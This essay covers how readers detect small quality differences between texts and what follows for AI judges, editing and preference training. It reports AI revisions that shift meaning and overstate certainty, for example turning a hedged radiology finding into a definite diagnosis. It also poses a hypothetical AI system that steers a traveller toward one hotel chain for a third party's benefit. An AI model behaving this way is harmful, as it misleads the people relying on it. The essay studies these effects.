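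*Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019), an eye-tracking study of texts with misspelled or scrambled words, shows how to assign versions of a text to participants. Each participant read every text in only one of its four versions, and a rotating schedule ensured that equal numbers of people saw each version.

Reading time is the main constraint. Rensink and Baldridge's observers compared two scatterplots in 1.6 seconds, but two 300-word texts take about two and a half minutes to read. At that rate, 100 comparisons at each of four gaps would take about 17 hours in total, or 50 minutes each for 20 readers. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) collected 1,500 forced choices on images from only five observers, who each judged 20 levels of distortion 15 times. The same number of text comparisons would take more than 60 hours.

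A staircase would save some of that time by concentrating comparisons near the threshold. Lilljebjörn and colleagues explain how to choose its steps. At the target share of correct picks, p, the steps up after wrong answers must balance the steps down after right ones:

step up × (1 − p) = step down × p

A 75% threshold calls for the three-to-one steps that Rensink and Baldridge used. If the steps are equal, the staircase settles where people are right half the time, which is no better than guessing between two options. Lilljebjörn and colleagues point out that an earlier study of car acceleration made this mistake. For a first experiment on text, fixed gaps are safer because they show the shape of the whole curve.

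### An invented result

The table gives invented figures for how often readers rejected the damaged version in 100 comparisons at each gap.

| Extra mistakes | Readers rejected the damaged version | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 57% |
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 77% | 76% |
| 8 | 91% | 92% |

The fitted curve is Thurstone's formula, rewritten so that the JND appears in it directly:

P(pick the clean version) = Φ(0.67 × d / J)

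Here d is the number of extra mistakes and J is the JND. The factor 0.67 makes the share 75% when d equals J. The best fit to the four results gives a J of about 3.9, so readers need about four extra mistakes to pick the clean version three times in four. The margin of error runs from about 3.2 to 4.9 if the 400 picks are independent. Picks from the same reader are not fully independent, so the true margin would be somewhat wider.

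Staircases and fitted curves should give similar thresholds. Harrison and colleagues measured thresholds with a staircase, and when Reda and colleagues fitted curves to the same choices, the resulting thresholds agreed with the original ones.

The result for one extra mistake could be due to guessing. If readers could not see any difference, there would still be about a 14% chance that they rejected the damaged version at least 56 times out of 100. The true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 65%, and detecting a 56–44 split reliably would take about 730 picks, by the sample-size formula used for votes between models. The curve's estimate of 57% assumes that accuracy rises smoothly from 50%, and the picks at one mistake can't confirm that estimate on their own. At two mistakes, guessing would produce the 64–36 split less than 1% of the time.

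Lapses of attention can distort the estimate. Readers sometimes click the wrong button or skip a text, and they do so even when the difference is obvious. *Learning to Observe* (2019), a study of visible changes to images, uses a common form of the psychometric function:

P = γ + (1 − γ) × f(x)

where γ is the share of correct answers from guessing and f rises from 0 to 1 with the size x of the difference. This curve allows for guessing but not for lapses, because it reaches 100% at large differences.

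Suppose the researcher adds a fifth pair with 16 extra mistakes, and readers pick the clean version in 97 of 100 comparisons. With a JND of 3.9, the curve predicts 99.7%, so three wrong picks would be very unlikely. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter to accommodate them, and three careless clicks on the easiest pair raise the estimated JND by almost a fifth, to 4.6.

The solution is to assume that readers are not paying attention on a share ℓ of comparisons and guess on those:

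P(pick the clean version) = (1 − ℓ) × Φ(0.67 × d / J) + ℓ/2

Fitting this curve to all five results gives a lapse rate of about 5% and a JND of about 3.6 for an attentive reader. The very easy pair helps show how often readers lapse, as long as the curve includes a lapse rate.

A single threshold can also hide differences between readers. If half the readers have a JND of 2 mistakes and half have a JND of 8, their combined picks reach 75% at about 3.5 mistakes, which matches neither group. Estimating a separate curve for each reader takes far more than 20 picks per person. With fewer picks, the researcher can still use the repeated pairs to check whether some readers are much more consistent than others.

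### Whether Weber's law holds for mistakes

To test the conjecture that extra mistakes are easier to notice in a nearly clean text, the researcher repeats the experiment with base texts that already contain 5 or 10 mistakes, adds 1, 2, 4, 8 or perhaps 16 more to one text in each pair, and measures a JND for each base text. Both texts in a pair contain the same starting mistakes, so they differ only in the extra ones.

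Weber's law in its simplest form cannot be right for these texts, because it would make the JND for a clean text zero, and in the invented result it was about four. Fechner's correction for weak stimuli avoids the problem:

JND = k × (E + n)

where E is the number of mistakes in the base text and n is a constant. A JND of 3.9 for the clean text fixes k × n at 3.9. If k is 0.3, then n is 13 and each mistake in the base text raises the JND by 0.3.

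| Mistakes in the base text | JND if it never changes | JND if k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 9.9 |

The corrected law predicts that the JNDs will lie on a rising straight line whose slope is the Weber fraction. If the JNDs stay the same or fall as the number of mistakes in the base text rises, the law is wrong for mistakes. They might fall if readers who have found three misspellings begin to look for more. The table includes a fourth base text, with 20 mistakes, because three are too few to tell a straight line from a gentle curve.

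The test needs many comparisons. With 400 for each base text, the researcher could easily distinguish a JND of 3.9 from one of 6.9, but could barely distinguish 3.9 from 5.4. If the Weber fraction k were 0.1, the JND would rise only from 3.9 to 4.9 as the base text went from 0 to 10 mistakes, and the experiment would probably miss the increase. If the measured JND stayed flat, the researcher could therefore rule out a large Weber fraction but not a small one.

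Experiments with physical stimuli suggest what to expect. Lilljebjörn and colleagues report an earlier simulator experiment by Baumgartner and colleagues, in which the JND for acceleration rose from 0.03 to 0.059 metres per second squared as the starting acceleration rose from 0.346 to 1.384. The JND grew roughly linearly, but its ratio to the starting acceleration fell from 8.7% to 4.3% because the line did not pass through zero. A researcher who tested only this ratio would have concluded that Weber's law failed, although the corrected version of the law fitted well.

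A rising JND for text would still have more than one explanation. Twenty mistakes in a 300-word text affect one word in 15, and *Character-based Surprisal* predicted that many errors would make reading harder, because readers lose the context they use to predict the next words. Readers might then need a larger difference because the text is harder to follow, without sensing how many mistakes it contains. Asking some readers to estimate the number of mistakes in each text would help distinguish these explanations.

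### From planted mistakes to real drafts

A threshold of about four misspellings may not hold for other kinds of flaws, other readers, or a different time limit or task. One false claim about the flask's vacuum seal could matter more than eight misspellings, and a reader might miss it more easily. *What is Good?* (2026) shows how much the kind of flaw can matter, though its researchers used AI models as judges. They had the models score passages of literature damaged in different ways. QwQ took off an average of 0.4 points for damaged vocabulary and 4.5 for damaged voice. DeepSeek-R1 also took off least for vocabulary, 0.41 points. QwQ's figures come from a single run, so the researchers treat the comparison as tentative.

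The readers and their goal matter too. Ten errors mattered to Appelman and Schmierbach's students but not measurably to their online readers. Razinsky's result suggests that even 48 mistakes in 500 words may not measurably reduce a text's persuasiveness, so a shopkeeper choosing between flask descriptions might reasonably care more about sales than about errors.

Real drafts differ in several ways at once, so a researcher can measure how much one property is worth in units of another. Suppose the researcher writes a livelier opening for the guide, adds mistakes to that version and compares it with the plain, clean one. If readers split evenly when the lively version has three mistakes, the livelier opening is worth three mistakes to them. Exam boards do something similar with the simplified pairs method when they look for the difference in marks at which examiners are evenly split. The number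 of mistakes would be different for a legal contract.

No one can measure how every feature of a draft trades off against the others, so for pairs that an AI system really produces, the practical choice is a rating scale that covers all the features together. A separate panel rates each draft on its own, and the difference between two drafts' average ratings is the quality gap. Other readers then choose between the drafts, and the researcher fits the same curve with rating points in place of mistakes. The result would be a JND in rating points for a particular type of text and reader.

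The panel that rates the texts must not include the people who choose between them, because a reader's ratings and choices reflect the same tastes and would agree too well. Errors in the ratings have the opposite effect. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, the average rating from nine people had an intraclass correlation of 0.74. With ratings that reliable, a measured gap of 10 points corresponds on average to a true gap of 7.4, so the estimated JND would be at least a third too large. The researcher can correct for this if she knows how reliable the ratings are, or she can reduce the error by recruiting more raters.

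A 75% threshold for drafts measures when people can tell which draft is better, not when they can tell that the drafts differ. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) illustrates this with two copies of a photograph, one grainy and one blurred. Anyone can see that they differ, but people asked which is closer to a perfect photograph may split almost evenly. The guide therefore calls its unit a "just-objectionable difference".

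### AI judges as a first pass

AI models can compare thousands of drafts in the time a person takes to read one, so developers would like to use them to find close pairs. Whether this works depends partly on how well the models detect small differences compared with people. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, using a statistical method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the properties of the questions. They applied it to ratings by people and by seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

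The method estimates a hidden quality for each text from the ratings it received. Choi and colleagues measured the distance in hidden quality between a judge's top-rated and bottom-rated texts, then divided each model's distance by the human distance. A ratio above 1 means the model spread the texts further apart than people did. Across 14 criteria and seven models, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 3.19 and was above 1 in 95 of the 98 combinations. It was closest to 1 for the coherence and wordiness of AI responses and for the relevance and coherence of summaries.

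A ratio above 1 is not evidence that the models detect finer differences than people do. Choi and colleagues call such models "insensitive" because they exaggerate differences compared with people. The ratio also depends on how often a judge uses the ends of the scale. Suppose two judges rank the texts identically and without error, but one gives the top score to the best 20% and the bottom score to the worst 20%, while the other gives these scores to only 5% each. If quality follows a bell curve, the distance for the second judge is about 1.5 times as large. Yet the second judge is no better at telling two texts apart and, if anything, separates fewer texts, since 90% of them share the middle scores.

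The study therefore doesn't measure a JND, and its method applies only to ratings on a scale, not to choices between two texts. Its other results suggest caution about using models in place of readers. The models' scores correlated with people's at about 0.2 to 0.5. Choi and colleagues also checked whether typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms in the instructions changed the models' ratings, and whether the ratings separated the texts reliably. No model passed both checks on every criterion.

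To screen pairs, the models would need to predict which ones people find hard, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. Broukhim and colleagues found that people agreed more with each other on pairs that AI ratings clearly separated. They suggest collecting fewer human ratings for those pairs and more for pairs the models rate about the same. However, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimated the quality of 1,600 summaries and how hard each was to judge after accounting for quality. The models' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37 with people's, but which summaries the models found hard had little relation to which ones people found hard, with a correlation of only 0.04 among the seven larger models.

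Both findings may be right, because a small gap is not the only thing that makes a pair hard to judge, as Van Daal and colleagues' essay judges suggested. AI ratings may detect some small gaps, as Broukhim and colleagues' result would require, but give researchers almost no information about what confuses people.

An AI judge could still save work early in the experiment by checking that versions with more mistakes score lower, flagging texts in which the planted mistakes changed the meaning, and helping to choose pairs of real drafts that cover a range of gaps. It couldn't locate the human threshold until the researcher had tested it on the same series as readers and compared the two curves. Even then, the comparison might hold for only one property, since Chen and colleagues found no single factor that converted models' thresholds for image damage into human ones. A judge that detects one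 missing requirement every time, as Qwen2.5-14B did, can confirm that a series is in the right order, but its choices don't show where readers begin to guess.

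## What follows when a difference goes unnoticed

A reader who cannot reliably tell which of two texts is better will often pick the worse one. This may do little harm, because if the texts are almost equal, the reader loses at most the small difference between them. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky reported a well-known form of this argument in the "Fashion and Style" section of *The Society of Mind*. His associate Edward Fredkin had observed that a choice gets harder as the options seem more equally attractive, even though it then matters less. Minsky named this Fredkin's paradox. It implies that a shopkeeper who spends twenty minutes choosing between two drafts that would sell equally well has wasted her time. In experiments, people spent too long choosing between options of similar value, and used their time better under a time limit.

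In Thurstone's model, the average loss is the quality gap multiplied by the chance of picking the worse draft:

average loss = Δ × Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

| Quality gap Δ | Chance of picking the worse draft | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 47% | 0.05σ |
| 0.36σ | 40% | 0.14σ |
| 0.95σ (one JND) | 25% | 0.24σ |
| 2σ | 8% | 0.16σ |
| 3σ | 2% | 0.05σ |

Readers lose little on average when the gap in quality between two outputs is small, because the worse one is nearly as good, or when it is large, because they rarely choose the worse one. The average loss is greatest, at about 0.24σ, when the gap is about 1.06σ, just above the JND. A reader whose impressions of an essay have a σ of four marks therefore loses at most about one mark on average, and a reader with a σ of ten marks loses at most 2.4.

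### Options that seem equal and are not

Fredkin's observation concerns how attractive two options seem, but the loss from choosing the worse one depends on how good they are. Suppose an AI system's drafts vary in quality as much as the shopkeeper's impressions of a single draft do (τ = σ). When two drafts seem exactly equal to her, there is about a one in three chance that the real gap is larger than a JND. If the drafts vary only a quarter as much, the chance is below 1%. An apparent tie is therefore reassuring only if she already knows that the system's drafts are usually close in quality.

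The model also assumes that her impression of each draft is roughly right on average, but her impression can't reflect a flaw she doesn't see. Suppose 500 people buy the flask after reading the false claim that its body is dishwasher-safe, one in twenty puts it in the dishwasher, and each of them gets a $30 refund. The false draft costs the shop $750. If the shopkeeper misses the word "body" and picks by chance, she loses $375 on average, however similar the drafts seemed. Spending a minute checking the manufacturer's specification would reduce that loss, but comparing the drafts' style for longer would not.

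Differences in code can go unnoticed in the same way. Two versions of a delivery rule may look alike and pass the same tests, even though one gives free delivery on orders of $50 or more and the other only on orders above $50. The difference matters only when someone spends exactly $50, which will happen every day if the shop's most popular product costs $50.

Similarity scores are a poor safeguard against such errors. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) give the example of a recipe in which 200 grams of butter becomes 800. Only one digit changes, but the dish is ruined, whereas rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms is harmless. They wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document, to compare details such as a recipe's ingredients and quantities. General-purpose similarity measures, including a language model acting as judge,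 explained at most 25% of the variation in these scores.

A missing "may" can also have serious consequences. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for the X-ray findings. An AI paraphrase dropped the hedge and gave the disease as the cause, which could lead a doctor to start treating it too early. When five language models rewrote sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, 30% to 49% of the rewrites, depending on the model, changed how certain the text sounded. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

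These figures come from an AI judge, which Belem and colleagues checked against the answers of 129 people who saw pairs of texts and said which communicated greater certainty. Their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that many readers would struggle to spot dropped hedges, especially when nobody has told them to look, though some of the pairs may have had no real difference to find.

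Minsky adds that a choice can be arbitrary in one case and still matter across many. A single car can drive on either side of the road, but many cars need a rule. Similarly, a clipped product description may be as good as a flowing one, but a catalogue that switches between them at random is harder to use. He suggests making each arbitrary choice the same way as before, which also saves thought. He would stop deliberating only when fairly sure that more thought would waste time, and a reader who has not checked the facts in two drafts can't be sure of that.

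### Small steps in one direction

Steps that are each harmless may add up to a harmful change, as with Luce's cups of coffee. An editor who asks an AI system to revise a text repeatedly and compares each version only with the previous one runs the same risk.

Suppose the system proposes 20 revisions, each 0.1σ worse than the current text, and the editor chooses between old and new each time. With independent errors, she accepts a worse version 47% of the time, so she accepts about nine of them and the text ends up about 0.9σ worse, close to one JND. If half of the revisions were 0.1σ better and half were 0.1σ worse, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the text would typically end within about 0.3σ of where it started. Her judgement is equally poor in both cases, but the results differ because the proposals lean in one direction only in the first.

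Language models seem to shift meaning in a consistent direction when they revise text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared people's revisions of essays with a model's revisions of the same essays, using embeddings to measure changes in meaning. People's revisions changed the meaning a little and in various directions. The model's revisions changed it more and mostly in a common direction, even when the instructions asked for minimal edits.

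*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed arguments through 11 rounds of revision by a model trained to make them more appropriate. The similarity score for individual edits fell by only 0.068, while the score for whole arguments fell by 0.243. The text became more generic and lost some of the writer's intent. The experiment used automatic scores, so it can't show whether a person approving each edit would have noticed the change.

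Drift may also slow or stop. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), a model repeatedly refined scientific abstracts. Most of the changes came in the first few rounds, and then their size fell exponentially to a small floor. If each round changes the text 70% as much as the round before, the total change, ignoring the floor, is at most about 3.3 times the change in the first round. Belem and colleagues found that for scientific sentences, most of the change in certainty came with the first rewrite. For radiology reports the change kept growing, and the share of sentences that one Claude model made more certain rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five. Drift that levels off is less dangerous, but the text still settles into a style that the model tends to produce and that the author may never have wanted.

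Laban and colleagues found a different pattern in longer documents. They gave 19 models pairs of tasks in which the second should undo the first and restore the original, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them again. After 20 tasks, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost about 25% of the content on average. Damage kept accumulating in a longer test of 100 tasks, though more slowly.

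About 80% of the lost content came from rare failures that each lowered the score by at least 10 points out of 100, usually with nearly perfect rounds in between, rather than from many small errors. More than half of GPT-5.4's runs contained at least one such failure by the end. Someone who compared each version with the last could catch many of these failures, but an editor would have to compare against the original to catch a slow drift. No human readers took part, so the study doesn't show how many of the failures people would miss. The models tested date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5.4 kept 71.5% of the content, compared with 14.7% for GPT-4o, which came out 16 months earlier.

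### How much a pick decides

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a pick contributes. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If either of two drafts is equally likely to be the better one, and a person picks the better one with probability p, her pick contains

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about which is better.

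| Share of correct picks | Bits per pick |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

Even at the JND, a pick contains less than a fifth of the information in a perfect one. Near 50%, a pick contains about 2.9δ² bits, where δ is the preference margin, so halving the margin leaves a quarter of the information. Dividing one bit by the information in a 55% pick shows that 139 such picks contain as much as one perfect pick. In practice they provide less because their information partly overlaps, and their majority would be right only about 88% of the time.

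When a person's pick contributes almost nothing, the outcome depends on how the system produced and ordered the options. Suppose a traveller asks an AI system for a holiday plan and gets four itineraries, all with hotels from the same chain. If she can't tell which is best, her pick is close to random, and even a perfect pick would not change the hotel chain. Choosing one of four options supplies at most 2 bits of information, while the system supplies 60 bits in writing a 60-word flask description if each word reflects just one bit of choice. Order matters too, since people tend to favour certain positions when they have little else to go on.

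This is not necessarily bad for the traveller. If the system reliably produces good itineraries, she will get a good one whichever she picks, but if it favours a hotel chain for someone else's benefit, picking among them won't protect her. Either way, the record of the transaction will show that she made the choice. She would have more influence if she rejected all four or asked for small independent hotels, because that would change the options.

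### Picks as training labels

A near-random pick may barely affect the person who makes it and still affect other people, because developers use such picks to train AI models. Wu tested this with reward models, which are trained to score the response an annotator chose above the one she rejected. Wu trained them on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after reversing the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. Random guesses are right half the time, so guessing on 20% of pairs does the same damage as reversing 10% of the labels.

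Wu trained two small models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). The table shows how much less often DeBERTa agreed with the original labels on 8,552 test pairs.

| Labels reversed | Equivalent share of guesses | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points |

Accuracy hardly changed until most of the labels were guesses, but the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma, equivalent to guessing on a third and two-thirds of pairs. Wu treats this as a loss of signal that developers would miss if they checked only accuracy. Some of this shrinkage is appropriate, though, because a model trained on unreliable labels should be less confident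 about each pair, and it can still rank responses correctly.

Wu also reversed 30% of labels, choosing pairs by the difference in their scores. Reversing the labels of the pairs with the smallest differences nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing those with the largest differences left it largely intact. DeBERTa's preference differed from the undamaged model's on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second, compared with 44% when half of all labels were reversed at random.

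If this result holds generally, the closest pairs matter most to training, which weakens the bounded-loss argument. But the experiment exaggerates the effect of guessing, because Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, while annotators who guessed would get about half of them right. Reversed labels train the model toward the opposite preference, whereas random labels teach it no preference.

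The result is also hard to explain. Wu suggests that close calls have a disproportionate influence on what the model learns. The training formula he used weights each pair's influence by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A pair with a difference of 0 has a weight of 0.5, and a pair with a difference of 3 has a weight of only 0.05. But reversing the label on the clear pair changes its difference to −3 and raises its weight to 0.95, which suggests that reversing clear pairs should do more harm. The discrepancy is difficult to resolve because Wu doesn't specify which model's scores he used to sort the pairs.

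*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, in simulated preference data, its method detected nearly all reversed labels when the difference within a pair was clear, but no method could undo reversals on close calls. This supports the claim that mistakes on close pairs are harder to repair, whether or not they do more damage.

Wu then tested what happens when damaged reward models choose responses. For each of 200 requests, a language model wrote 64 responses, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, a procedure called best-of-N selection. The undamaged reward model then scored the selected response. Selecting with the undamaged model raised that score by 0.335, but when 50% of the labels had been randomly reversed, the gain was effectively zero. The damaged model's own scores still rose as N grew, so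 a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

Some failure at 50% was inevitable, since labels reversed half the time contain no information about which response is better. But the model's scores were not random. Without preferences to learn from, it tended to rank responses by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

The undamaged model was an imperfect standard because its training labels already contained errors. Wu estimates the error rate at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the annotators, though if both groups made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 25% of the time. The experiment also covers only part of developers' process. No person judged the selected responses, and Wu didn't use the damaged reward models to train a language model.

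Developers' reward models are usually much larger than Wu's, with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and may tolerate more noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a different dataset. When half the labels were arbitrary, the model scored 76% and 63% on two standard tests of reward models, a moderate decline. When all of them were arbitrary, it scored 53% and 45%, about the same as guessing. *PaTaRM* (2025) likewise found that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model fell to chance when half the labels were reversed. The paper's own method kept some ability to rank responses with those labels, which the paper attributes partly to the model's earlier training.
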